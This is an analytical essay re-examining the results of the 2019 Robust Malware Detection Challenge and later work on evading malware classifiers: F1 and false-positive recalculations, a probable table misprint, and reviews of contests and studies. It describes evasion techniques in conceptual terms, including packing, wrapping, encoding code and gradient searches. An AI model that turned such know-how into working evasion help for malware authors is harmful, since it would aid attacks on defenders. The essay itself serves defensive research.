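| Lowest F1, all tests | GRAMS 0.895 | NNNN 0.883 | NNWC 0.880 | RC 0.797 | AME-AT 0.670 |
| Highest evasion rate, all tests | NNNN 5.4% | GRAMS 9.7% | NNWC 10.8% | RC 27.2% | AME-AT 44.3% |

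The rule ALFA-group first announced was F1 against the strongest attack that the organisers ran on the network, and the second row is the closest available match to it. Under that rule, AME-AT would have won and GRAMS would have come third, unless a supplied attack missing from the published table had changed the order.

AME-AT would have been a poor choice. The GRAMS attack file, prepared without access to the network, cut AME-AT's F1 to 0.670, about what a detector that flags every file would score. The organisers' attacks had access to AME-AT's weights but did not expose this weakness, much as direct attacks had failed on Kouzemtchenko's distilled networks while transferred ones succeeded. The organisers' attacks lowered no network's F1 by more than 0.010 from its score on unaltered malware, and the order in the second row is the same as on unaltered malware, so with these attacks the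 announced rule would mostly have rewarded ordinary accuracy.

The rule behind the first row has a different fault, which is that it can make a network's worst case better than its result on unaltered malware. An attacker can always leave a file alone, so that should never happen. GRAMS, NNWC and NNNN all scored higher under the strongest submitted attack than on unaltered malware, because the added imports made the malware easier for them to detect. NNWC gained most, from 0.880 to 0.917. The third row corrects this by including every published test. GRAMS still comes first, and NNWC drops from second to third.

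The Delft team entered both tracks, and its own attack determined most of the scores in the first row. The GRAMS defence had trained against a close relative of that attack, which might have given it an unfair advantage. Without the GRAMS attack file, GRAMS would still have won, by a wider margin, with a lowest score of 0.933 against 0.922 for NNWC, 0.921 for RC, 0.903 for NNNN and 0.778 for AME-AT. If the contest had received only the two GAN attacks, AGA and GwT, RC would have won and GRAMS would have come third.

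TU Delft described its submissions as the most robust against both the organisers' holdout malware and the competitors' altered vectors. If the holdout malware was unaltered, this description does not fit the GRAMS network alone, because AME-AT and RC both had higher F1 scores on unaltered malware. It would fit if RC was also a Delft entry. Across unaltered malware and the other teams' three attack files, RC had the highest worst-case score, 0.918, followed by GRAMS with 0.905.

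### The false alarms behind the scores

Verwer and colleagues do not give the false-positive rates of the submitted networks, but their two tables contain enough information to calculate them. For a test set with equal numbers of malicious and benign files, the F1 formula can be rearranged to give the false-positive rate $f$ from the evasion rate $e$:

$$f=\frac{2(1-e)}{F_1}-2+e.$$

The AGA and GwT attacks make this especially simple. None of their malware evaded the submitted defences, so $e=0$ and

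$$f=\frac{2}{F_1}-2.$$

All of NNNN's errors under these attacks were false positives, so its F1 of 0.910 corresponds to a false-positive rate of $2/0.910-2$, or 19.8%.

The attacks do not change the benign files, so each network should have the same false-positive rate in every column. The rates from the other columns are within about 0.3 percentage points of those from the AGA and GwT columns, which is about the difference rounding would produce.

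The columns would agree just as well if the test had used half as many benign files as malicious ones, although the true false-positive rates would then be twice as high. Their agreement therefore does not prove that the classes were equal in size. The evidence for equal classes comes from the organisers' files. ALFA-group's evaluation settings for the challenge give 3,800 as the number of files to use, and in the group's 2018 code the same setting applies to each class separately. The resulting false-positive rates are also plausible. The formula gives 10.8% for the undefended network and 11.0% for the one trained against rFGSM, while Al-Dujaili and colleagues measured 8.2% and 11.8% on networks of the same two kinds in 2018.

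The next table shows the calculated rates and what they would mean for 10,000 files of which 1% are malicious. It assumes that nobody has altered the malware.

| Defence | False-positive rate | Malware caught, of 100 | False alarms, from 9,900 benign files | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNNN | 19.8% | 95 | about 1,960 | 4.6% |
| NNWC | 13.7% | 89 | about 1,350 | 6.2% |
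| GRAMS | 11.4% | 92 | about 1,130 | 7.5% |
| AME-AT | 10.7% | 94 | about 1,060 | 8.1% |
| RC | 9.9% | 93 | about 980 | 8.7% |

About one in 22 alarms from NNNN would be correct, and about one in 13 from GRAMS. On the balanced test set, even NNNN's alarms are correct more than 80% of the time.

The rates also help explain the tie. On 3,800 malicious files altered by the GRAMS attack and 3,800 benign files, NNNN missed about 103 fewer malicious files than the GRAMS defence but raised about 318 more false alarms. NNNN is therefore better on this test if missing a malicious file is more than about three times as bad as raising a false alarm. GRAMS has the higher F1 score because, near these scores, one extra missed file reduces F1 by only about as much as 1.2 extra false alarms.

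The number of extra false alarms NNNN raises for each extra piece of malware it catches, compared with GRAMS, depends on the share of files that are malicious. Most security teams would probably accept three. If only 1% of files are malicious, however, NNNN catches between two and three more malicious files in every 10,000 files and raises about 830 more false alarms, which is more than 300 for each additional piece of malware caught.

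Later contests ruled out detectors with false-positive rates as high as those of the five 2019 networks. In Microsoft's 2020 evasion competition, a valid defence had to keep its false-positive rate at or below 1% and detect at least 90% of malware (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020, *Against All Odds*). A 2025 competition on Android malware also required a false-positive rate below 1% (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025, *DeepTrust*). If 1% of files were malicious, almost half of the alarms from a detector that just met Microsoft's limits would be correct. The 2019 networks had false-positive rates 10 to 20 times the 1% limit, though the contests used different test files.

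A network's false-positive rate depends partly on its threshold, the malware score above which it raises an alarm. Raising NNNN's threshold would reduce false alarms but let more malware through. The network would remain monotone, so added imports still could not help an attacker. If NNNN missed less than 8.0% of malware at a threshold that gave it the same 11.4% false-positive rate as GRAMS, it would be better than GRAMS even on unaltered malware. Verwer and colleagues give each network's results at only one threshold, so we cannot tell from their tables whether NNNN is a worse detector or just has a lower threshold.

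### The strongest known attack was missing

The white-box tests used only attacks the organisers supplied. One of these, rFGSM, had done worse than topkr, the Delft team's best search, on every hardened network in the team's own tests. But the team entered topkr in the contest only as a file of finished vectors. Verwer and colleagues report no test in which topkr used a submitted network's weights to search for vectors that evaded it.

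This gap matters most for the GRAMS defence. The submitted network was trained with topk+. In the team's earlier experiments, using the topkr attack with direct access to another network trained the same way cut that network's F1 to 0.863, below NNNN's lowest published score of 0.883. If the submitted network was equally vulnerable, NNNN would have had the better worst-case F1 as well as the lower evasion rate.

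The submitted network had trained for longer, which did not help it against rFGSM but might have helped against a stronger search such as topkr.

A slightly higher evasion rate would reverse the order. By the formula, with a false-positive rate of 11.4%, the GRAMS defence falls below an F1 of 0.883 once its evasion rate passes about 12%. The Grosse attack reached 9.7%, so topkr would need to get only about 2.3 percentage points more malware through. On the earlier network it reached 16.0%.

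If NNNN's verdicts are monotone, its worst-case F1 on these files is its score on unaltered malware, 0.883, and NNWC's is likewise 0.880. For the other three networks, the published results give only upper limits on the worst-case F1, since stronger attacks could lower their scores further. These limits are 0.895 for GRAMS, 0.797 for RC and 0.670 for AME-AT. RC and AME-AT are therefore below both non-negative networks, and only GRAMS could be ahead of NNNN.

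The test would have required little new work, because the organisers had the submitted networks and the Delft team had the code for topkr, which it later published.

### A probable misprint

Alongside the five submissions, Verwer and colleagues list a network trained against rFGSM, the best defence from the organisers' 2018 study. Its evasion rates are almost identical to AME-AT's, but its F1 scores are very different. Solving the F1 formula for the evasion rate gives

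$$e=\frac{2-F_1(2+f)}{2-F_1}.$$

This network's F1 of 0.948 under AGA and GwT implies a false-positive rate of 11.0%. The third row of the table below shows the evasion rates (%) recalculated from that rate and the network's other F1 scores.

| | Unaltered | rFGSM | BGA | Grosse | GRAMS | ENA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rFGSM network, published evasion | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 44.3 | 27.6 |
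| rFGSM network, published F1 | 0.921 | 0.918 | 0.892 | 0.604 | 0.519 | 0.790 |
| rFGSM network, evasion implied by F1 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 10.7 | 52.0 | 61.1 | 27.5 |
| AME-AT, published evasion | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 44.3 | 29.6 |

The published F1 and evasion rates cannot both be right. An evasion rate of 6.3% under the Grosse attack would give an F1 of about 0.92, not the published 0.604. Someone probably copied most of AME-AT's evasion rates into the wrong row. AME-AT's own evasion rates agree with its F1 scores, so the error does not seem to affect it.

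Earlier experiments also support the F1 scores. In 2018, the Grosse attack evaded the organisers' rFGSM network 35.0% of the time, so 52.0% is much more plausible than 6.3%. The Delft team's rFGSM network had an F1 of 0.521 under a direct topkr attack, close to the 0.519 here.

That second match is surprising, because the GRAMS attack file was supposed to be blind and a direct attack should do better than a blind one. The team may have prepared its file against a similar rFGSM network, which would also help explain why the file did so badly against the team's own defence.

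The correction changes how the submissions compare with earlier work. The 2018 defence looks about as good as AME-AT on the published evasion rates but does much worse on the F1 scores. Its lowest F1 score was 0.519 under the submitted attacks and 0.604 under the attacks the organisers supplied, and all five submissions did better on both. This is one of the clearest results of the defend track, and it holds whichever submission deserved to win.

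### How much could be chance?

Verwer and colleagues publish no margins of error. Part of the uncertainty comes from the choice of test files, since another 3,800 malware samples from the same collection would have given slightly different rates. The standard error of an evasion rate, its typical chance variation, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{e(1-e)}{3{,}800}}.$$

At an evasion rate of 4%, the standard error from the choice of malicious files is about 0.3 percentage points. F1 also varies with the choice of benign files. Assuming 3,800 files in each class, the two sources together give a standard error of about 0.003 for the leading networks' F1 scores and about 0.004 for the difference between two networks.

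| Comparison | Difference in lowest F1 | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| GRAMS over NNWC, submitted attacks | 0.005 | about 1 |
| GRAMS over NNNN, submitted attacks | 0.021 | about 5 |
| AME-AT over GRAMS, organisers' attacks | 0.022 | about 5 |
| GRAMS over NNNN, all tests | 0.012 | almost 3 |
| NNNN over NNWC, all tests | 0.003 | less than 1 |

The choice of test files could easily explain why GRAMS finished ahead of NNWC under the reported rule, but it is very unlikely to explain the difference between GRAMS and NNNN. These estimates treat the networks' errors as independent, although all the networks classified the same files. Comparing the networks file by file would usually be more precise, but it would require each network's classification of each file.

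With those verdicts, the organisers could have used bootstrapping, which draws many new test sets at random from the original and recalculates the ranking each time. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026), on a contest for detecting errors in image-reading AI models, reports a leaderboard based on 25,000 such draws, with 95% intervals for both scores and ranks. For neighbouring systems near the top of the English ranking, the estimated probability that the higher one would outrank the lower was only 0.32 to 0.45.

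Contests around 2019 rarely reported statistical tests of their rankings. *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* (Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 150 contests with 549 tasks and found that only 6% of the tasks reported a statistical test. The team also recalculated the rankings for tasks from 2015 in which programs outlined structures in medical images. When they resampled the test cases, first place was stable in only 9% to 21% of tasks, depending on the metric. In one task, a small change to the metric moved the last of ten algorithms to first place.

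The malware challenge had a much larger test set than most of those contests, where the median was 20 cases, so its ranking is less sensitive to the choice of files. A larger test set does not make the ranking less sensitive to the choice of metric, however. The difference between the reported and announced rules moved AME-AT from last place to first.

Training adds uncertainty that the standard errors leave out. A neural network starts from random weights and sees its training files in random order, so two runs of the same method can produce different detectors. Each team submitted one network, and Verwer and colleagues report no repeated runs. The three networks trained against rFGSM give a rough idea of how much results can vary:

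| Network trained against rFGSM | Unaltered malware missed | False positives | Evasion under the Grosse attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers, 2018 | 5.7% | 11.8% | 35.0% |
| Delft team's tests | 7.2% | 8.6% (calculated) | not reported |
| Contest baseline | 5.3% (calculated) | 11.0% (calculated) | 52.0% (calculated) |

The false-positive rates differ by up to 3.2 percentage points, several times the standard error of about 0.5 points. Under the Grosse attack, evasion differs by 17 points. Differences in the training data or the length of training may explain some of this, so the table does not isolate the effect of random starting weights. Still, if retraining a network with the same method could change its results by even a quarter as much, a second run could have changed the order of GRAMS, NNWC and NNNN.

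The small number of entries also limits the result, although five defences is not unusually few for this kind of contest. The 2020 competition received only two valid ones, according to CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020). A ranking of five networks is weak evidence about the methods behind them unless the teams had similar resources. NNNN was about 200 times larger than NNWC, and the Delft team gave its final network extra computing time. Nobody outside the contest knows how long the other teams trained their networks or how many versions they tried. AME-AT might have failed because of its mixture of experts, or because its team trained it against weak attacks.

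The main account of the results also comes from people with a stake in them, the organisers and the Delft team, and no other team has published its own. The joint authors openly reported several awkward findings, including that unaltered malware would have won the attack track and that NNNN might be preferable to GRAMS in practice. They did not release the other teams' networks or the verdicts on individual files, so outsiders can check whether the published numbers are consistent but cannot repeat the tests.

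## Do the results carry over to working Windows programs?

Nobody edited or ran a program in the Robust Malware Detection Challenge, and everyone assumed that each altered vector described malware that would still work. The detectors used only the import list, whereas commercial products combine many kinds of evidence. The published evasion rates are therefore for vectors, and would apply directly to real files only if malware authors could do no more than add imports. In practice, malware authors can do much more.

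### When imports can disappear

The addition-only rule describes something attackers do. In a 2020 contest that used working files, the team with the best attack added many unused imports to its malware, according to CUJO AI. But the team also disguised the malicious code itself, which had no equivalent in the 2019 challenge.

The organisers banned removing imports because the source code was missing, but malware authors usually have their own. Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, which announced a similar contest in 2019, acknowledges that real attackers more often change the source code or how they compile it than edit a finished file. Besides replacing imports, many authors pack their malware, compressing the original program inside a new one, so the visible import list belongs mostly to the unpacking code.

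Verwer and colleagues end their paper by suggesting that a future contest should let attackers remove some system calls or replace them with others. That would change the position of the two non-negative networks, NNWC and NNNN, more than any other. If their verdicts are monotone and an attacker removes a set of imports $R$ from malware $x$ and adds a set $A$, then

$$s\big((x\setminus R)\cup A\big)\ \ge\ s(x\setminus R)\qquad\text{and}\qquad s(x\setminus R)\ \le\ s(x).$$

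Additions still never help the attacker, by the first inequality, while removals never hurt and may help a great deal, by the second. Suppose a detector gives 3, 2 and 1 points to the three imports of some malware and flags any file with 4 points or more. The malware scores 6, and no addition can get it past the detector. If the attacker replaces the first import with an equivalent function worth 0 points, the score falls to 3 and the detector no longer flags the file.

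A defender could want a wider guarantee that malware stays above the threshold after losing any $r$ imports. In the example, this fails even at $r=1$, and lowering the threshold to 3 would flag more harmless programs. A file with no imports gets the lowest score from a monotone detector, so a detector that classifies any file as benign must classify that one as benign too. It therefore cannot guarantee detection after every possible removal.

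The networks hardened by adversarial training never had a guarantee. However, all the malware used in the organisers' training procedure and in the contest's tests kept its original imports, so the networks' evasion rates don't show how well they would detect malware with an import missing.

### Where the files came from

The organisers' 2018 collection, probably the source of the challenge's data, contained 34,995 malicious and 19,696 benign files. Al-Dujaili and colleagues used 19,000 of each, so they left out nearly half of the malware and hardly any of the benign files. They don't explain how they chose which files to use.

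The challenge's labelling rule, which dropped every file that only a minority of antivirus products flagged, probably makes detectors look better on both altered and unaltered malware. Attackers in the contest had to disguise programs that most products already recognised, and malware that only a few products catch is likely to need less disguise. Other researchers use a lower threshold. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) uses two Android collections, one of which counts an app as malware once four products flag it.

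The malware came from VirusShare and the benign files from download sites, so a detector can score well by learning features that reveal a file's source, such as the imports of popular installers. Those features may be useless on files from elsewhere. I expect this also inflates the measured detection rate, but it could raise or lower the measured rate of false alarms. Download sites offer many obscure utilities, which may look more suspicious than the software on an office computer, and few of the system files that make up much of a Windows installation.

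The results may also not carry over to newer malware. A detector in use has to recognise malware written after its training ended, but Al-Dujaili and colleagues give no dates for their files and do not say how they chose which ones to keep for testing. If they split the files at random, as is usual, the networks trained on malware from the same period as the test malware. *BODMAS Malware Dataset* contains 57,293 dated Windows malware samples from August 2019 to September 2020, in 581 families, or about 99 per family on average. A random split of these samples would put close relatives of most test files into the training set, but the dates let researchers train on earlier months and test on later ones.

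The import list contains a smaller leak of the same kind. The organisers' code also used the test files to build the list, so every import of every test file had a position in it, which would not be true of a new program.

Most of these choices make the networks look more accurate than they would be in use, by an unknown amount. They matter less for comparing entries, since all the teams used the same data.

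### Fifty working files in 2019

Two contests did require working malware. The security company Endgame ran the first in August 2019 with the antivirus tester MRG Effitas and VMRay, which makes software for running suspicious files in isolation. Contestants received 50 malicious Windows programs to alter and three detectors to evade, with full access to the detectors' code and parameters. A file earned one point for each detector it evaded, so the maximum score was 150. An altered file counted only if it ran and showed the same signs of infection as the original.

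*Shallow Security* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2019) describes the three target models from a contestant's point of view. The first was MalConv, the raw-byte network from Fleshman and colleagues' experiments, and the second was its non-negative version. The third, LightGBM, was a set of decision trees that used a file's headers, imports, text strings and other properties.

About 70 people registered and 11 evaded at least one detector, according to MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest*. William Fleshman, apparently the first author of the paper on non-negative networks, was the first to reach 150 points, and another contestant did so hours later. Ceschin and colleagues also evaded all three detectors with all 50 files. Contestants succeeded by adding data or whole sections, often copied from benign programs, by packing the malware, or by wrapping it inside a new, ordinary-looking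 program.

The non-negative network did as badly as the others. Its scores for the files that Ceschin and colleagues altered suggest why:

| Non-negative MalConv, 50 malware files | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | all malicious | all benign |
| Median confidence in that verdict | 60.4% | 98.4% |
| Files with confidence above 95% | 1 | 42 |

The non-negative network had barely recognised the original malware. Elastic writes that the organisers adjusted the thresholds until the detectors caught every competition file, which raised the false-positive rates of both neural networks above 50%. On a fresh Windows installation, Ceschin and colleagues found that the non-negative network flagged 87.7% of the 448 programs as malicious, ordinary MalConv flagged 71.2%, and LightGBM flagged none. Yet the non-negative network classified all 50 disguised malware samples as benign.

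Twenty of the altered files also received the same confidence, 98.41%, and another ten received 98.65%, although the malware inside them came from many different families. The network was most likely scoring the wrapper and the added material, which the files had in common. Wrapping gives the detector a new outer file to read and moves the old bytes, so some of the patterns that triggered detection can disappear. It is therefore not an addition in the sense of the monotonicity proof.

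That doesn't explain everything, because Ceschin and colleagues report that appending 10,000 or more text strings from benign programs also affected all three detectors significantly. A truly monotone detector should have withstood this. The padding flaw that Fleshman and colleagues found let only 0.6% of files through in their tests. Ceschin and colleagues also say the network has a softmax output for each class. If that is accurate, non-negative weights alone did not make its verdict monotone, and they may not have done so in the challenge for the same reason.

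The contest also cast doubt on the idea that adding to a program never breaks it. MRG Effitas reports that adding new sections made some of the malware useless, and Ceschin and colleagues found that appending data stopped some remote-control programs from working properly. Neither problem involved imports, but a contest that uses only vectors cannot detect such failures.

Antivirus software could still catch files that evaded the three detectors. When Ceschin and colleagues submitted their files to VirusTotal, fewer products flagged each altered file than its original, but some products still flagged most of the altered files. MRG Effitas notes that traditional signatures still catch most files with appended data. Elastic said that none of the three models was fit for production as presented.

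### What PEberus added in 2020

Microsoft's 2020 edition let teams submit detectors as well as attacks. Attackers could send files to a detector and see its verdict, but not its parameters. Five attackers evaded at least one of the three detectors while keeping their malware working.

The winning defence was PEberus, by Quiring and colleagues. It flags a file if any one of its parts does, so an attacker has to get past all of them at once:

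- Three checks look for signs of tampering: data in gaps that are normally empty, an unusually large block at the end of the file, and duplicate sections.
- Four decision-tree models use different selections of file properties. All of them ignore the file's header fields, which attackers can easily rewrite.
- A monotone model counts short byte patterns, so extra benign content cannot lower its score.
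- A set of hand-written signatures recognises well-known malware families.
- A memory of files already flagged catches attackers who keep submitting slight variations.

None of this is adversarial training. The monotone model is the part most similar to the challenge's entries, and including it makes sense under the "any part" rule because the other parts can catch malware that it misses.

The rule has a cost in false alarms. If part $i$ has a false-positive rate of $f_i$, the rate for the whole system satisfies

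$$f\ \le\ \sum_i f_i,$$

with equality when no two parts raise a false alarm on the same file. Under the contest's 1% limit, ten parts that never overlap could have 0.1% each. NNNN, at about 19.8%, could not have joined such a system without a far higher threshold.

Of the altered files that passed the check for working malware, 23% evaded PEberus, 58% the second-placed defence and 94% the organisers' baseline. The organisers checked a file only after it had evaded at least one detector, so the total excludes files that evaded none, and these rates are not comparable with those from the 2019 challenge.

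PEberus's results depended on the type of attack. One attacker used an automated search to add content from benign files, and none of the files evaded PEberus. Another attached self-made digital signatures and succeeded with 18% of the files. Only one team succeeded with all 50 files, by encoding the malicious code so that a detector could not read it without running the program. PEberus, like the import-based networks, never runs a file. It held up well against added content but failed when the malicious code was concealed, and a monotone import detector would probably do the same.

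That team, which included Ceschin and Botacin from the 2019 contest, had also built the second-placed defence, so one of the detectors it evaded was its own. CUJO AI again found a smaller effect on commercial products. For ten of the files, an average of 79% of the products at VirusTotal flagged the originals and 62% flagged the winning versions.

CUJO AI also describes a bug that, for the last five days of the contest, made the system accept every altered file as working, including files that crashed. As a result, a different contestant finished first, then lost first place when the organisers found the error. Nobody could have noticed such a bug in the 2019 challenge, because it had no real programs to test.

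### Does training on vectors protect against edited programs?

Altered malware for adversarial training is much faster to produce as vectors than as programs. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) timed two attacks on Windows malware. Projected gradient descent (PGD) took 0.002 seconds per example, and AIMED took 45.3 seconds. PGD is a standard attack that follows the gradient in small steps and ignores whether the result could be a real file, while AIMED modifies the actual file. At those speeds, generating examples one at a time for 50 passes through the challenge's 15,200 malicious training files would take about 25 minutes with PGD and 13 months with AIMED.

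Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether unrealistic examples, which are easier to produce, could replace realistic ones for hardening models. They hardened models with each kind, using equal numbers of examples, and then attacked them with realistic methods. The unrealistic examples effectively protected models that detect the network traffic of botnets (groups of hijacked computers), and they helped text classifiers a little. They did not protect Windows malware detectors against the attack on real files, and generating more of them did not help.

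To explain this, the researchers compared where the two kinds of attack moved each example. They also defined an attack's aggressiveness as

$$\frac{D(x,\hat{x})}{D(x,x^{nn})},$$

where $D$ is distance, $\hat{x}$ is the altered version of $x$, and $x^{nn}$ is the nearest original example that the model correctly places in the class the attacker is aiming for. On Windows malware, PGD moved files in different directions from AIMED and much less far. A model trained on PGD's examples was therefore preparing for the wrong changes.

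The Dyrmishi study is the most direct evidence against carrying the challenge's results over to real files, but its setup differed from the challenge's. The challenge's searches obeyed at least one realistic constraint and could change hundreds of entries. Bostani and colleagues also class the study among those that rely on basic retraining, which adds a fixed batch of altered examples to the training data, whereas the challenge generated new ones throughout training.

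Bostani and colleagues' own study is more favourable to training on vectors. They trained over 1,000 Android detectors and tested them with two realistic attacks, PK-Greedy, which requires full knowledge of the detector, and EvadeDroid, which works without access to its internals. The table below covers neural networks. The JSMA attack edits only the vector. The last two columns give the robust accuracy (the share of altered malware still detected) that each network gained from its training, in per cent.

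| Features | Most changes allowed | Trained against | Under PK-Greedy | Under EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, sparse | 50 | JSMA | 59.3 | 48.4 |
| 10,000, sparse | 50 | PK-Greedy | 63.6 | 0.3 |
| 10,000, sparse | 80 | JSMA | 36.3 | 50.9 |
| 10,000, sparse | 80 | EvadeDroid | 0.0 | 17.7 |
| 379, dense | 90 | JSMA | 47.8 | 61.0 |
| 379, dense | 90 | PK-Greedy | 63.2 | 31.0 |
| 379, dense | 50 | JSMA | 51.2 | 65.4 |
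| 379, dense | 50 | EvadeDroid | 86.0 | 84.8 |

With 10,000 sparse features, training on unrealistic vectors gave useful protection against both realistic attacks, while training on one realistic attack gave little or no protection against the other. With 379 dense features, EvadeDroid was by far the best attack to train against. The challenge's 22,761 import features are closer to the first case, which is encouraging for entries like GRAMS. But even in that case, training on JSMA never gained more than 60 points, and the experiments used Android apps, so the results may not carry over to Windows programs.

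This training hardly affected the neural networks' F1 on unaltered apps. With the sparse features and a limit of 50 changes, F1 was 88.9% without hardening and 89.0% with JSMA hardening. However, training a linear model against PGD with up to 100 changes cut its F1 from 86.1% to 72.6%.

Other studies disagree. Bostani and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Cortellazzi and colleagues, an extended version of *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, agreed with Dyrmishi and colleagues that realistic examples give better protection. They also cite a 2023 study by Lucas and colleagues, in which unrealistic examples made detectors that read raw bytes reasonably robust but significantly worse on unaltered files. The results probably differ because the features, models and attacks differ, and none of these studies tests a Windows detector that reads only imports.

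A compromise is to work out in advance which feature changes real edits can produce, and then search only among those. Bostani and other colleagues used this approach in *Level Up with ML Vulnerability Identification* (2025), also on Android. In the larger study, a similar shortcut reduced the time per realistic example from over 200 seconds to about one second, though a single training pass against PK-Greedy could still take 15 hours. The challenge's addition-only rule was a crude constraint of the same type. A Windows version would also have to include the replacements and removals that a malware author can make, and researchers would have to test those changes on working programs.

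## What have later attacks and competitions shown?

Newer attacks with access to a detector's weights have defeated detectors hardened by adversarial training, the approach behind the GRAMS defence. In the clearest example, from 2025, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi used a search called sigma-binary to evade an rFGSM-trained Android detector almost every time.

### A search for the fewest changes

Like the rounding methods in the organisers' kit, sigma-binary lets features take fractional values during the search. It also penalises an approximate count of the changed features. If $\delta_i$ is the change to feature $i$ and $d$ is the number of features, the penalty is

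$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is a small positive constant. With $\sigma=0.01$, a change of 0.01 adds about 0.01 to the sum, a change of 0.1 adds 0.5, and a full bit adds 0.99. An exact count would jump from 0 to 1 as soon as a feature moved and would give the search no gradient to follow. The attack also resets very small changes to zero. It resets more of them while the malware is evading detection and fewer while it is not.

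Prioritised rounding then turns the fractions into bits. It sorts the features from largest change to smallest and flips them one at a time until the detector's verdict is "benign". The malware in the GRAMS example gets past the detector with import A or import B alone, but not with both. If the search ends with A at 0.7 and B at 0.9, ordinary rounding adds both and fails. Prioritised rounding adds B first and stops there, because the malware already gets past the detector.

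Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tested eight detectors on a collection of 23,196 Android apps, using the 10,000 most common features. The table shows the evasion rates in per cent for an undefended network and the three detectors that used adversarial training:

| Detector | Up to 10 changes | Up to 50 changes | No limit | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 3.1 |
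| Trained against rFGSM | 51.4 | 92.0 | 99.5 | 6.5 |
| Trained against a mixture of attacks (AT-MaxMA) | 23.3 | 65.2 | 96.6 | 9.6 |
| PAD-SMA | 36.3 | 89.8 | 94.6 | 10.4 |

PAD-SMA combines a malware detector with a second network that looks for signs of tampering, and trains both on altered malware. The other four detectors with a tampering check had no adversarial training, and more than 90% of the malware evaded each of them within ten changes. AT-MaxMA did best when the attacker could make only a few changes, but no detector withstood attacks with no limit on the number of changes.

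Older attacks already evaded the rFGSM-trained detector up to 89.2% of the time, so the new search only partly explains these results. The choice of attack mattered more for AT-MaxMA, where one older method succeeded 32.8% of the time and sigma-binary 96.6%. A defender who had tried only the older method would have thought AT-MaxMA fairly robust.

How well PAD-SMA works depends heavily on what the attacker knows. The sigma-binary attack got 3.3% of the malware through when it targeted only the malware detector, and 94.6% when it also targeted the tampering check. A defense with a very low evasion rate against the blind attacks of 2019 could still have a weakness of this size.

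These figures do not translate directly into evasion rates for the 2019 entries. The Android features include permissions, app components and network addresses as well as system functions, and the published rounding procedure can remove features as well as add them. The attacker also had the detector's weights. The "no limit" column is closest to the contest, which allowed unlimited additions, but the GRAMS defence was trained against a stronger search than rFGSM and might have done better. The study did not include a monotone detector, which cannot be evaded by additions alone, however strong the search.

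No later study appears to have run GRAMS against a new detector, attacked the submitted 2019 networks or reused the challenge's data.

Repeated retraining has worked better in at least one study on real Windows files. In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) altered malware until it evaded the current detector, added the successful files to the training data, retrained the detector and attacked again. Ordinary detectors and those retrained only once often remained vulnerable, with evasion rates of up to 90%. After repeated rounds, the rates fell to between 0% and 1.89%, and each successful evasion required up to a hundred times as many queries.

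The final attacker targeted the newest detector, which is a harder test than using files prepared in advance. But it used the same attack program as in training, and the organisers' 2018 networks had also looked robust against that program. The researchers also ran the experiment separately for each of three malware families.

### Was the 2019 contest the first of its kind?

The 2019 challenge was the first malware contest to take both its attacks and its defences from outside teams. Verwer and colleagues believed it was the first contest of any kind to do so, but a competition on images had done it two years earlier.

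Google Brain organised that competition for the 2017 NIPS conference, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018). It was also much larger, with 107 teams entering defences, 91 entering attacks that aimed for any wrong label, and 65 entering attacks that aimed for a particular one, according to *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018). The organisers ran every attack against every defence. They limited how much an attack could change each colour value, choosing a maximum between 4 and 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. *CAAD 2018* (2018), on a follow-up contest, lists the same range and a time limit of 500 seconds for 100 images.

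Like the malware teams, attackers in 2017 could not query the defences. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) describes the method that won both attack tracks. Its non-targeted attack used eight networks at once, four of them hardened, whereas GRAMS used one.

The winning defence used a network that removed the effects of an attack from an image before classification. Its designers report in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) that they trained it on 14 kinds of attack and averaged the outputs of four classifiers in the final entry. The score for defences was their average accuracy over all attacks, which hid a serious weakness in the winner. Its accuracy fell to 11.8% on some attacks, according to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017).

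Averaging scores would also have been misleading in 2019. RC and NNNN both averaged an F1 of 0.906 over the four submitted attack files, but RC's lowest score was 0.797 and NNNN's was 0.901. The malware organisers used the worst case instead, which was better for judging defences but not for judging attacks.

The Adversarial Vision Challenge of 2018 let attackers query each defence. They saw only the label it chose, and *Guessing Smart* (2018), by the runner-up in the targeted attack track, gives the limit as 1,000 queries per image. There was no fixed limit on the size of a change. Attackers instead looked for the smallest change that worked, and the five best non-targeted attacks determined how robust each defence was. If $a(x)$ is the image that attack $a$ produces from the original $x$, and only successful attacks count, a defence's score over $N$ images is

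$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\min_{a}\lVert a(x)-x\rVert_2.$$

A higher score is better for the defender because it means even the best attack had to change the images more. The winning defence, from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), scored 11.41% higher than the runner-up.

Letting attackers query the detectors would have prevented attacks from doing worse than unaltered malware, a problem in the 2019 contest, because attackers would have left alone any file the detector already missed. A malware contest could also score detectors by the number of imports an attacker must add to evade them. It would need a maximum score, because adding imports can never get detected malware past a monotone detector.

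### Defending against unknown attacks

An earlier malware competition took place at the start of 2019, at a workshop on Artificial Intelligence for Cyber Security (AICS). The MIT Lincoln Laboratory prepared the altered malware, and teams entered only defences. Li, Li and colleagues (2020) describe the contest and their winning entry in *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware*.

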